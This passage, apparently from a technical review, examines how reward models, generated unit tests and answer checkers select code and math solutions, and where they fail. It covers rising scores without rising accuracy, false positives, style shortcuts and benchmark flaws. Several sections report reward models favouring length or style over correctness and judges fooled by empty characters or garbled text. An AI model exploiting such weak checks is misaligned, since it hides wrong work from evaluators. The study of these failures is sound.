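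Model size doesn't explain the differences, since OffsetBias has the highest accuracy on MBPP-Plus with 8 billion parameters, while Nemotron has 340 billion. OffsetBias shares its name with the dataset of well-formed but faulty replies described earlier, and the pairs in that dataset may help a reward model detect mistakes in code. However, about a tenth of Skywork-Reward's training mix comes from the same dataset, and its Llama version is still near chance, so a modest share of these pairs isn't enough.

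Preferring longer replies is one way to score below chance. The length baseline, which does this, is right in 50% of pairs on MATH but only 31% on MBPP-Plus, where the reply with the incorrect program is usually longer. Always choosing the shorter reply on MBPP-Plus would be right about 69% of the time, as often as Athene 70B. A reward model that learned to favor longer explanations in chat would lose accuracy on MBPP-Plus but not on MATH.

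PPE's prompt may have made this worse. Some policy models wrote almost the same program 32 times, so Frick and colleagues asked for comments explaining each part of the code. Comments don't affect whether a program passes its tests, but they are part of the text a reward model scores.

Frick and colleagues don't state whether the best-of-K column gives the peak or the final value, but the length baseline suggests that it is the peak. The baseline ranks the wrong program higher in 69% of pairs, so at K = 32 it should do much worse than a single sample. Yet its figure is 56.8%, which is higher than InternLM2 7B's. A single sample is therefore probably right about 56% of the time. If so, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron never gained noticeably from extra programs, while at their best ArmoRM gained about 4 points and OffsetBias about 25.

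Over all five benchmarks, every reward model in the table ends at least 2.8 points below its peak. Part of this drop is noise, because the peak is the highest of 32 points on a curve, and each curve for one policy model and one benchmark uses only about 128 prompts. Noise is less likely to explain the largest drops, such as InternLM2 7B's fall from 56.5% to 46.2% on replies by Claude 3 Haiku.

Like chat reward models, Claude 3.5 has trouble judging these programs by reading them. With its better prompt, it picked the correct reply in 86% of MATH pairs but only 54% of MBPP-Plus pairs.

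### ArmoRM against generated tests

PPE's reward models saw only the text, although the MBPP-Plus prompts included examples that software could have run. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ArmoRM directly with methods that run the code. Their method picks the program that passes the most tests written by CodeRM-8B, a language model trained to write them. The baselines MBR-Exec and CodeT used tests written by Llama-3.1-70B. All figures are percentages.

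| Benchmark and policy model | Random pick | ArmoRM | MBR-Exec | CodeT | CodeRM-8B tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanEval+* | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.7 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0 | 83.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| *MBPP+* | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2 | 48.4 | 50.0 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
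| Llama-3-70B | 69.3 | 70.6 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 75.2 |

On HumanEval+, ArmoRM improves on a random pick with all four policy models, by up to 8.6 points. On MBPP+, it does worse than a random pick with three of the four, by 0.8 to 3.9 points, though the 0.8-point loss could easily be chance. The MBPP+ results agree with PPE, where ArmoRM ranked MBPP-Plus programs only slightly better than chance, although PPE used different policy models and prompts. Whether a researcher concluded that ArmoRM can recognise correct code would therefore depend on which of these two similar sets of short Python problems they used.

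Voting with CodeRM-8B's tests beats ArmoRM in all eight rows, by 1.8 to 18.3 points. The older execution methods are less consistent. CodeT does worse than ArmoRM on MBPP+ with Llama-3-70B, and MBR-Exec gains almost nothing on MBPP+. In DOCE, MBR-Exec used the hidden tests' inputs and gained 18 to 26 points on HumanEval with CodeLlama. Better inputs may account for part of those gains, though the comparison is rough because the policy models differ.

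On LiveCodeBench, ArmoRM beat MBR-Exec and CodeT with all four policy models. With GPT-4o-mini, it got 36.3%, compared with 35.1% for CodeT and 34.8% for a random pick. So running the code isn't automatically better if a language model has to supply the tests. But Ma and colleagues used only 168 of the benchmark's problems, so ArmoRM's lead over CodeT is two problems at most. CodeRM-8B's tests still beat ArmoRM by about 2 points with both Llama policy models.

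Ma and colleagues didn't include a filter by visible tests. In DOCE, that filter raised CodeLlama 7B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 13.3% to 29.6%. On hard problems, a few examples with reliable expected outputs may help more than many generated ones, since a test writer that can't solve the problem will often get the expected output wrong.

### How wrong tests can cancel out

A reward model usually gives the same program the same score, so rerunning it doesn't correct a mistake. A language model can write a new test each time, and some of the errors in those tests then cancel out.

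Suppose a correct program passes 70% of the generated tests, because many of the expected outputs are wrong, and an incorrect program passes 60%. If passes and failures are all independent and we choose the program that passes more tests, flipping a coin to settle ties, we choose the correct one 55% of the time with one test, 68% with 10 and 93% with 100. Tests that are almost useless individually can identify the better program, as long as they favour it on average. But if the test writer keeps making the same mistake as the incorrect program, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

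Ma and colleagues generated 200 programs and 100 tests per problem on HumanEval+. Accuracy rose with the number of tests for every combination of program writer and test writer they tried. With GPT-4o writing the tests, the gains were 11 points for programs by Llama-3-8B and 5 points for programs by Llama-3-70B. The gains were largest on the harder problems. Gemma-2-27B was a much worse test writer than Llama-3.1-70B when each wrote one test per problem, but about as good when each wrote 100.

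Adding programs was less reliable than adding tests. In one combination, accuracy fell as the number of programs grew. Ma and colleagues compare this with the math verifier whose results got worse beyond 400 samples, and suggest that a larger pool contains more wrong programs that happen to pass the tests. Choosing programs by generated tests can therefore also suffer from over-optimization.

Researchers trained CodeRM-8B to write tests that separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Llama-3.1-70B first wrote tests for problems with known solutions, and the researchers ran each test on the known solution. If the solution failed, Llama-3.1-70B used the error message to repair the test. A weaker model then wrote incorrect programs, and the researchers discarded tests that didn't reject them. CodeRM-8B learned to imitate the remaining tests, and with only 8 billion parameters it did about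 as well as Llama-3.1-70B.

Generated tests can also replace ground-truth labels during training. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model served as the reward for training a 14-billion-parameter one. The improvement was comparable to that from ground-truth labels.

The drawback of running the code is the computation it takes, since 200 programs and 100 tests mean 20,000 runs for one problem. *CodeScaler* (2026) introduces a reward model built for code and reports that it selects programs about as well as methods based on unit tests, with a tenth of the delay. If independent comparisons confirm this, the weakness of chat reward models on code would come more from their training than from a general need to run the program. OffsetBias's 74% on MBPP-Plus also suggests this.

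The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends relying on execution whenever tests are available. It suggests using preference-based rewards only for secondary goals, such as the quality of the reasoning, and preferably only for programs that already pass the tests.

### Judges that see the program run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 language models that also accept images judge code better after seeing what it does. The researchers had built a website where users gave a task to two anonymous models, ran both programs and voted for the better one. Each judge saw the user's prompts and the two final replies, and predicted whether the user had voted for the first reply, the second or a tie. In a second condition, the judge also saw the results of running the code, such as text output or a screenshot of a web page.

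Over 4,731 votes, the extra information helped 13 of the 15 judges. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, the highest in the study. The two exceptions were both InternVL3 models, and the larger one's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

Screenshots may have been the problem for these two models. They lost accuracy on web pages, games, diagrams and other tasks with visual output, but each gained 4 to 5 points in the problem-solving category, which covers algorithms and logic.

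This experiment scores judges on how well they predict human preference. A user may prefer an attractive page with a hidden bug to a plain one that works, and a judge that predicts this vote counts as accurate. The voters had also seen the programs run, so part of the gain may come simply from showing the judge what the voters saw. The experiment shows that running a program reveals things that most judges miss in its text, but it doesn't measure how many of those things concern correctness.

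### Patches to whole repositories

Recent work has moved from short functions to changes in large software projects. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for this, has 500 tasks. Each consists of a repository and a description of an issue, and a patch counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the oracle from the usable methods on this benchmark. GPT-5.4 nano writes eight patches per task, and every selection method chooses from the same stored patches. The hidden tests only grade the final choice and measure coverage.

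Running code is harder at this scale. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out that each task may need its own software environment, and that test results can be too coarse to separate the patches. Methods that only read a patch avoid this setup, but they are less reliable and sometimes respond to style instead of function. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that tests can't distinguish between patches that pass the same number of them, while a learned score can. Earlier studies found that combining the two improved selection.

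*SWE-Master* (2026) takes an intermediate approach by having a model, SWE-World, predict what would happen if the tests ran. SWE-World was trained on real test reports. It simulates the evaluation three times for each attempt at a task, and the attempt with the highest average result is selected. Averaging can reduce some of the model's random errors, but not a misunderstanding that it repeats each time.

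The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) divides the learned methods into those that score each patch separately and those that compare patches. It notes that scoring patches separately takes fewer calls to the verifier but requires calibration on an absolute scale. Calibration matters less than this suggests when choosing among patches for the same issue, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

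SWE-RM and SWE-World are both trained for software tasks, so their results are weak evidence of how a chat reward model would do on whole repositories. Most of the evidence on chat reward models and code comes from short Python functions written by policy models from 2023 and 2024.

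## How far answer checks and unit tests can be trusted

Measuring coverage and the selection gap requires an oracle to mark each sample right or wrong, but the oracle sometimes accepts a wrong solution (a false positive) or rejects a correct one (a false negative). False positives raise coverage, and raise it more as N grows, because a problem counts as solved if even one sample is accepted. False negatives hardly affect coverage at large N, as long as the oracle accepts some correct solutions to the problem, but they lower the measured accuracy of any method that selects one solution. Both kinds of error therefore tend to make the selection gap look wider than it is.

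### Matching final answers

In math, the answer check is usually a short program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. For GSM8K, Brown and colleagues extracted the text after "####" in the solution. They counted the answer as correct if it matched the reference exactly or if a function that allows for differences in notation classified the two as equivalent.

Answer-checking functions miss many equivalent answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a checker that rejected 0.028672 because the reference was the equal fraction 448/15625. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases where the answer differs from the reference only by a space or a plus sign in front of an infinity symbol. Checkers can also give different results for the same answer. In one example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a solution gave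 two correct lists in the opposite order from the reference, and one rule-based checker accepted it while two others rejected it.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on problems from four math training sets, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a harder set. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger policy models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

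Rejecting correct solutions can widen the selection gap. Suppose coverage is 95% and the oracle rejects a random 14% of the correct solutions to each problem. With many samples, coverage stays at about 95%, but a chooser that always picks a correct solution and has no information about which format the oracle accepts would score only 82%. That leaves a 13-point gap with no selection errors. The effect is smaller if the rejections are concentrated on a few problems, because coverage then falls too. In majority voting, a checker that fails to match equivalent answers also splits their votes. None of this should matter much on GSM8K, where the answers are plain numbers.

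A language model can judge equivalence more flexibly, but it may accept wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of 500 answers to MATH problems and wrongly accepted none. A language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Huang and colleagues got better results by using a judge only for answers that the rules had rejected. However, they found that empty characters or garbled text could easily fool every judge that writes out its reasoning. A policy model may produce such text very rarely, but the text is much more likely to appear at least once in 10,000 samples than in a single sample.

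### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer check also accepts lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues graded 105 GSM8K solutions by hand, three from each of 35 problems. The table groups the problems by how often the smaller Llama model got them right.

| Share of samples marked correct | Solutions read | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
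| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 91% of the solutions had valid reasoning. The three in the last column all belong to a problem about a man who bets on horses. He loses $5 on the first race, wins $11 on the second, and loses 1.5 times his winnings on the third. The third loss is $16.50, so he loses an average of $3.50 per race. The reference solution multiplies 1.5 by 10 instead of 11 and arrives at $3. The larger Llama model never gave this wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the oracle recorded the problem as unsolved. The smaller model sometimes made a mistake that led to $3, and the oracle marked those answers correct.

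This check is evidence that a better chooser could have found correct solutions by following their steps. Even among the problems that the model rarely solved, 11 of the 12 solutions with a valid reference contained sound steps that a chooser could follow. If the model had written nonsense and then guessed the right number, a chooser would have had to solve the problem itself. These 12 solutions come from only four problems, though, so the true share with sound steps could be considerably lower.

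The check also covers only GSM8K, whereas the 57-point gap at 10,000 samples was on MATH. GSM8K problems take several steps of arithmetic, and it is hard to reach the right number without doing most of them correctly. Many MATH problems have short answers that are easier to guess. Nobody in the study read the MATH solutions, so the 91% may not hold for MATH.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions to harder problems, from MATH, AIME and the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH. Annotators looked for skipped steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. In one solution with a correct final answer, the policy model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318, when it is about 3.847. In another, it assumed three values of an unknown function without justification.

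Flawed reasoning behind right answers was more common on harder problems, and drawing more samples didn't get rid of it. It was also more common in general-purpose models than in math models. On AIME, even a 1.5-billion-parameter math model had a lower rate of flawed reasoning than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

On AIME, Wang and colleagues compared coverage with best-of-N accuracy, using a math reward model as the chooser. Coverage was much higher than best-of-N accuracy when a program checked the final answers, but the difference shrank when people checked the reasoning. Part of the selection gap on hard problems therefore consists of lucky answers that a good chooser should reject. The size of that part depends on how strictly people judge the reasoning. These annotators counted missing steps as flaws, although a model may reach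 an answer soundly without writing every step down.

Proof checkers avoid false positives by accepting only valid formal proofs, but someone must first translate the problem into a formal language such as Lean, which is often difficult.

### Tests that reject correct programs

For code, the oracle runs hidden tests, and the same program can pass on one run and fail on another. Brown and colleagues found unstable tests in 34 of the 300 problems (11.3%) in SWE-bench Lite, a set of repository tasks like SWE-bench Verified. On 30 of the 34, even the reference patch sometimes failed. Two problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference patches sort the items, but some of the policy model's patches didn't, and passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order.

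Repeated sampling makes it likely that some patch will pass an unstable test by luck. If each of 250 patches has a 10% chance of passing, at least one almost certainly will. Brown and colleagues ran the unstable tests 11 times for each patch and took a majority vote. If the runs are independent, the vote would cut the chance that any of the 250 passes to about 7%. When they left out the 34 problems with unstable tests, coverage followed the same trend.

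The tests in CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems, sometimes reject solutions that the dataset lists as correct. They rejected at least one such solution on 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number.

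To reduce false positives, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) created more tests by altering existing test inputs and filtered out poorly tested problems. Together, these steps cut the dataset's estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%, but some of the altered inputs were no longer valid.

Human review doesn't reliably remove tests that are too strict. Three experts had reviewed each problem for SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that engineers later audited. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One test, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so it fails any correct patch that gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for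 extra functionality. For example, one task described a single bug in a function, but its tests covered three bugs.

The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems in the benchmark, and the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500.

If the tests require a function name that the issue doesn't give, no selection method can tell from the issue which of two working patches uses that name. But a model may remember the name from its training data, so higher coverage on such tasks can reflect better memory rather than better programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter and the software version that introduced it.

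OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers who reviewed the same tasks found 249 broken (34.1%). Strict tests and incomplete descriptions were again among the main faults. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the other review did so in 4.1%.

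Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% of the benchmark by the lower count of broken tasks, or 14% by the higher count.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

An audit of failed tasks mostly finds tests that are too strict. *UTBoost* (2025) instead ran additional tests on patches that had passed, and found that the original tests were too lax: 92 of 584 patches on SWE-bench Verified (15.7%) and 170 of 599 on SWE-bench Lite (28.4%) were wrong.

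*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an incorrect patch that passed because the tests for a curve-fitting function covered only data with missing values in both x and y. It also reports that weak tests affect 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but inflate scores by only 2.3%. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found many suspicious patches whose correctness was uncertain because the issue did not fully specify the requirements.

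*CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that the original CodeContests tests rejected only 81.5% of a collection of wrong programs. New tests, revised repeatedly to correct their errors, rejected 90.9%. Simply adding more tests to another version of the dataset raised the figure almost as much, but those tests also rejected more correct programs. These results aren't comparable with the 4% false positive rate reported for CodeContests, which came from programs sampled from a model.

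Tests can be more reliable when experts curate them. *AetherCode* (2025) combined automated test generation with expert curation, and its tests correctly classified every program in its collection. This suggests that they catch ordinary mistakes, but a policy model that writes thousands of programs per problem may make mistakes that aren't in the collection.

### How false positives limit repeated sampling

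Suppose 1% of a policy model's programs are correct, 1% are wrong but pass the tests, and the other 98% fail. On average, half of the passing programs are then wrong, however many the model writes. The table shows, in percentages, what happens if the software returns a random passing program.

| N | At least one program passes | At least one program is correct | The returned program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
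| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 86.7 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

The second column shows the coverage a researcher would report. At N = 100, it is 23 points higher than the true coverage in the third column.

These tests reject 99% of wrong programs, so they are much better than the original CodeContests tests. But on the hard problem, correct programs are as rare as wrong ones that pass, so only about half of the passing programs are correct. If 40% of all the programs were correct, the same tests would make 98.5% of the passing programs correct. If passing is treated as the highest possible score, the tail ratio is about 0.01, which is low enough for an easy problem but not for a hard one. With tests that let through 18% of wrong programs, only about 5% of the passing programs would be correct on the hard problem.

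Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws"), measured how far unit tests can be trusted on HumanEval and MBPP. They sampled programs until one passed the original tests, then ran it on the extended tests. One program that passed the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests didn't catch this because they contained only whole numbers.

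Programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they couldn't match it even with unlimited samples. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. At least part of the pattern may simply follow from the arithmetic above. A weaker model writes fewer correct programs, so wrong ones make up more of those that pass, even if its wrong programs are no more likely to pass than a stronger model's.

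The extended tests have faults too. Stroebl and colleagues left out 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause of these failures was a bug in how the extended tests compare large numbers.

Because a wrong program can be worse than none, they also counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong program that passed the tests as a loss, and no passing program as 0. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in their main comparison.

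The risk that a program that passes the tests is wrong grows with each attempt, because the remaining tasks get harder. In a theoretical model with values taken from Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy and the policy model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. On the first attempt, 16% of the programs that pass are wrong. That share rises to 42% on the second attempt, when most of the easy tasks are finished, and to 58% on the third.

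If wrong programs cost nothing, accuracy levels off but, unlike that of best-of-N, can't fall, since this method keeps the first program that passes.

The incorrect programs that passed the tests also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less well than the correct ones. A selection method that reads the code might therefore help pick among passing programs, even if it detects only style, but Stroebl and colleagues didn't test this.

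## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts good selection

Directly measuring how well a reward model selects solutions takes a lot of computation. Testing best-of-1,024 on 500 problems, for example, requires scoring 512,000 solutions. Developers therefore often use a benchmark instead, a fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions, and count how often the model scores the correct one higher. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind, but its math results predicted selection performance poorly.

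### One wrong solution or nine

Each problem in RewardBench's math split pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without preference training, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, which has one correct solution and nine incorrect ones per problem. A reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so guessing gives 10%.

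In the AceMath paper, Liu and colleagues tested reward models on both benchmarks, which use problems from MATH500.

| Reward model | RewardBench math | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |

Individual comparisons must be much harder for ArmoRM on RewardMATH than on RewardBench, because the larger number of wrong solutions can't explain its fall. ArmoRM gets 1.3% of its RewardBench comparisons wrong. At that error rate, it would get at least one of RewardMATH's nine comparisons per problem wrong on at most 11.7% of problems, and so would score at least 88%.

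ArmoRM can score 20.5% and still get most pairwise comparisons right. If the scores of correct and incorrect solutions follow bell curves of equal width, 20.5% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 64%, and Qwen's 68.5% to about 93%. PPE's figure for ArmoRM on MATH was 71%, which is roughly consistent with the 64% estimate. Both figures suggest that ArmoRM prefers the correct solution more often than chance, but not reliably.

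Reward models also rank differently on RewardBench and RewardMATH. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, a 1.4-billion-parameter OASST model ranked near the top on RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than the model in last place on RewardBench. It appears to be the model whose best-of-8,192 picks on GSM8K were less accurate than a single sample. A high rank on RewardMATH, the harder benchmark, doesn't guarantee good selection either. InternLM2 7B scored highest on it in those tests but did worse than majority voting on all seven datasets in the AceMath comparison.

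### The shortcut in writing style

Human-written solutions often skip steps that language models usually write out. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. A reward model could therefore do well on RewardBench's math split by recognizing human writing, without checking the mathematics.

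Chat reward models may be reacting here to differences such as tone or layout between a textbook solution and the output of a model without preference training. Length alone probably doesn't explain their scores, because a preference for longer replies would tend to make them choose the wrong solutions, and many of them score above 95%. *reWordBench* shows that such scores can be fragile, as changing only the answer format of math problems lowered ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

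RewardMATH reduces the style differences between correct and incorrect solutions by having GPT-4 rewrite each human solution step by step. Some differences remain because the rewritten solutions share one model's style, while the incorrect ones come from various models.

### Which designs track best-of-N

To find out which features of a benchmark matter, Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs, using 14 reward models that included both chat and process reward models. They had each reward model select from up to 1,024 solutions to every MATH500 problem and fitted two curves, one to the true accuracy, $f(x)$, and one to the reward model's score, $g(x)$. The variable $x$ measures how far selection moves the output away from a random sample, and it grows slowly with N. They then computed

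$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $k$ marks the strongest selection tested. If scores and accuracy rise together, γ is close to 0. If scores keep rising while accuracy stalls or falls, γ is large. In their experiments, γ closely tracked best-of-64 accuracy on both MATH500 and the Gaokao exam problems.

For eight of the designs, the table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores explains. The last two columns are for different policy models.

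| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by GPT-4 without preference training (RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One by a person | One by a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One by a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
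| One GPT-4o rewrite | Three by random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One GPT-4o rewrite | Nine by random models (RewardMATH) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles (RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Scores from RewardBench's design barely correlate with γ. Replacing only the human solutions or only the unusual GPT-4 ones helps little, but replacing both raises r² to 0.82 and 0.60, still with one pair per problem. Adding eight more incorrect solutions gives a smaller improvement, so most of RewardMATH's advantage seems to come from using solutions that are harder to tell apart by style. Three solutions from different models are also much more useful than three versions of the same mistake.

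With only 14 reward models, small differences between the best benchmark designs mean little. The mix of reward models may also inflate their r². If the math reward models are better at selecting solutions than the chat reward models, a benchmark can get a high r² by separating the two groups, even if it ranks the chat reward models badly. Because the benchmark and the best-of-N tests both use the MATH500 problems, these correlations may not hold for other kinds of mathematics.

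Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark to maximize its correlation with γ. The designs that correlated most strongly with γ were not the best predictors of reinforcement learning results with the same reward models.

### Crossing correctness with style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) used GPT-4o to write both a correct and an incorrect reply to each prompt, and then to produce each reply in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The styles match in three pairs, the correct reply has the more elaborate style in three, and the incorrect reply does in the other three. In math, correct and incorrect replies in the same style have almost the same average length.

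One coding task requires rounding a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect program uses Python's built-in `round`, which turns 14.5 into 14. Its detailed version includes the false claim that `round` does what the task requires. A reward model can't reliably reject this program unless it has learned how Python rounds.

The table shows pairwise accuracy, in percent, on 529 math samples and 228 code samples.

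| Reward model | Math: style favors correct | Math: same style | Math: style favors wrong | Code: style favors correct | Code: same style | Code: style favors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama 8B | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.0 | 69.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 73.1 | 64.2 | 48.3 | 78.8 | 53.7 | 27.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
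| InternLM2 7B | 75.5 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 76.3 | 50.0 | 22.8 |

Skywork-Reward-Llama averages 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code over all nine pairs. When style favors the wrong reply, it averages 46.6% across the benchmark's four domains (math, code, chat and safety). Its safety score in that case is about 93%, and without safety the average would be 31%.

Skywork's scores on math depend strongly on style, but also on correctness, even though its accuracy is only 28.4%, far below chance, when style favors the wrong reply. If a score depended only on style, any accuracy it gained when style favored the correct reply would be lost when style favored the wrong one. The two accuracies would then add up to 100%, and accuracy on pairs in the same style would be 50%. Skywork's two accuracies add up to 116%, and it gets 65.9% when the styles match.

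InternLM2 7B's results on code are consistent with a score that doesn't depend on correctness. Its two figures add up to 99.1%, and it gets exactly 50.0% when the styles match. This doesn't prove that correctness has no effect on the score, but the results give no evidence that the reward model can detect bugs in these programs.

A reward model can resist style and still select poorly. InternLM2 20B's accuracy on math barely changes with style, but it picks the correct reply in only about two thirds of pairs. It also had the lowest average of the four chat reward models in the AceMath comparison. Results on code don't transfer well between benchmarks. OffsetBias led the chat reward models on PPE's code pairs, but it scored 53.7% on RM-Bench's same-style code pairs, which is within the margin of error of chance. The errors in RM-Bench may be subtler, since GPT-4o wrote all of its programs.

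Liu and colleagues also compared RM-Bench scores with best-of-N results for Tulu-2-13B on MATH and HumanEval. Reward models with higher RM-Bench scores tended to bring larger gains over the policy model's single most probable reply, but the paper only plots this relationship and gives no coefficient. Its often-cited correlation of 0.55 is for reinforcement learning with only four reward models and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). For best-of-N on math, the follow-up by Kim and colleagues gives a clearer estimate for this design, with the r² values of 0.41 and 0.32 in the table above.

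### RewardBench 2 and its successors

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the link between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N performance on a much larger set of reward models. Most prompts in their benchmark have one correct reply and three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% on those prompts. The benchmark has no code part, and its math part has 183 questions that people had asked chatbots, ranging from middle-school geometry to college calculus. The researchers used majority votes to find suitable sets of replies, then checked each set by hand.

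Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result on seven other benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. For each prompt in those benchmarks, Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 replies and each reward model picked one. Scores on the math part of RewardBench 2 predicted results especially well on GSM8K, MATH and, perhaps surprisingly, the coding benchmark HumanEval+.

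The underlying language model may explain part of this. Malik and colleagues trained many reward models and found that those built on Qwen2.5-7B did better on math than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The choice of preference data showed no such clear pattern. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a similar link for eight language models acting as judges, whose MATH and RewardMATH scores had a correlation of 0.83. A model that is good at math and coding may be better at recognizing correct solutions in both.

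Benchmarks from 2026 have mostly moved away from testing correctness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N, but it tests whether replies suit individual users. *RMGAP* (2026) tests diverse preferences. One of its leading reward models reaches 70% on pairs, while the best result for picking one reply out of four is 49%. These figures are roughly consistent, because if scores are normally distributed, a pairwise accuracy of 70% implies about 47% on a choice among four.

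### What a correlation can't establish about one reward model

A correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models is useful for avoiding bad ones but less useful for choosing among the best, because correlation depends on how widely the scores vary. If we compared only reward models whose benchmark scores varied a third as much, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would fall to about 0.5. It can even become negative. Frick and colleagues found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning.

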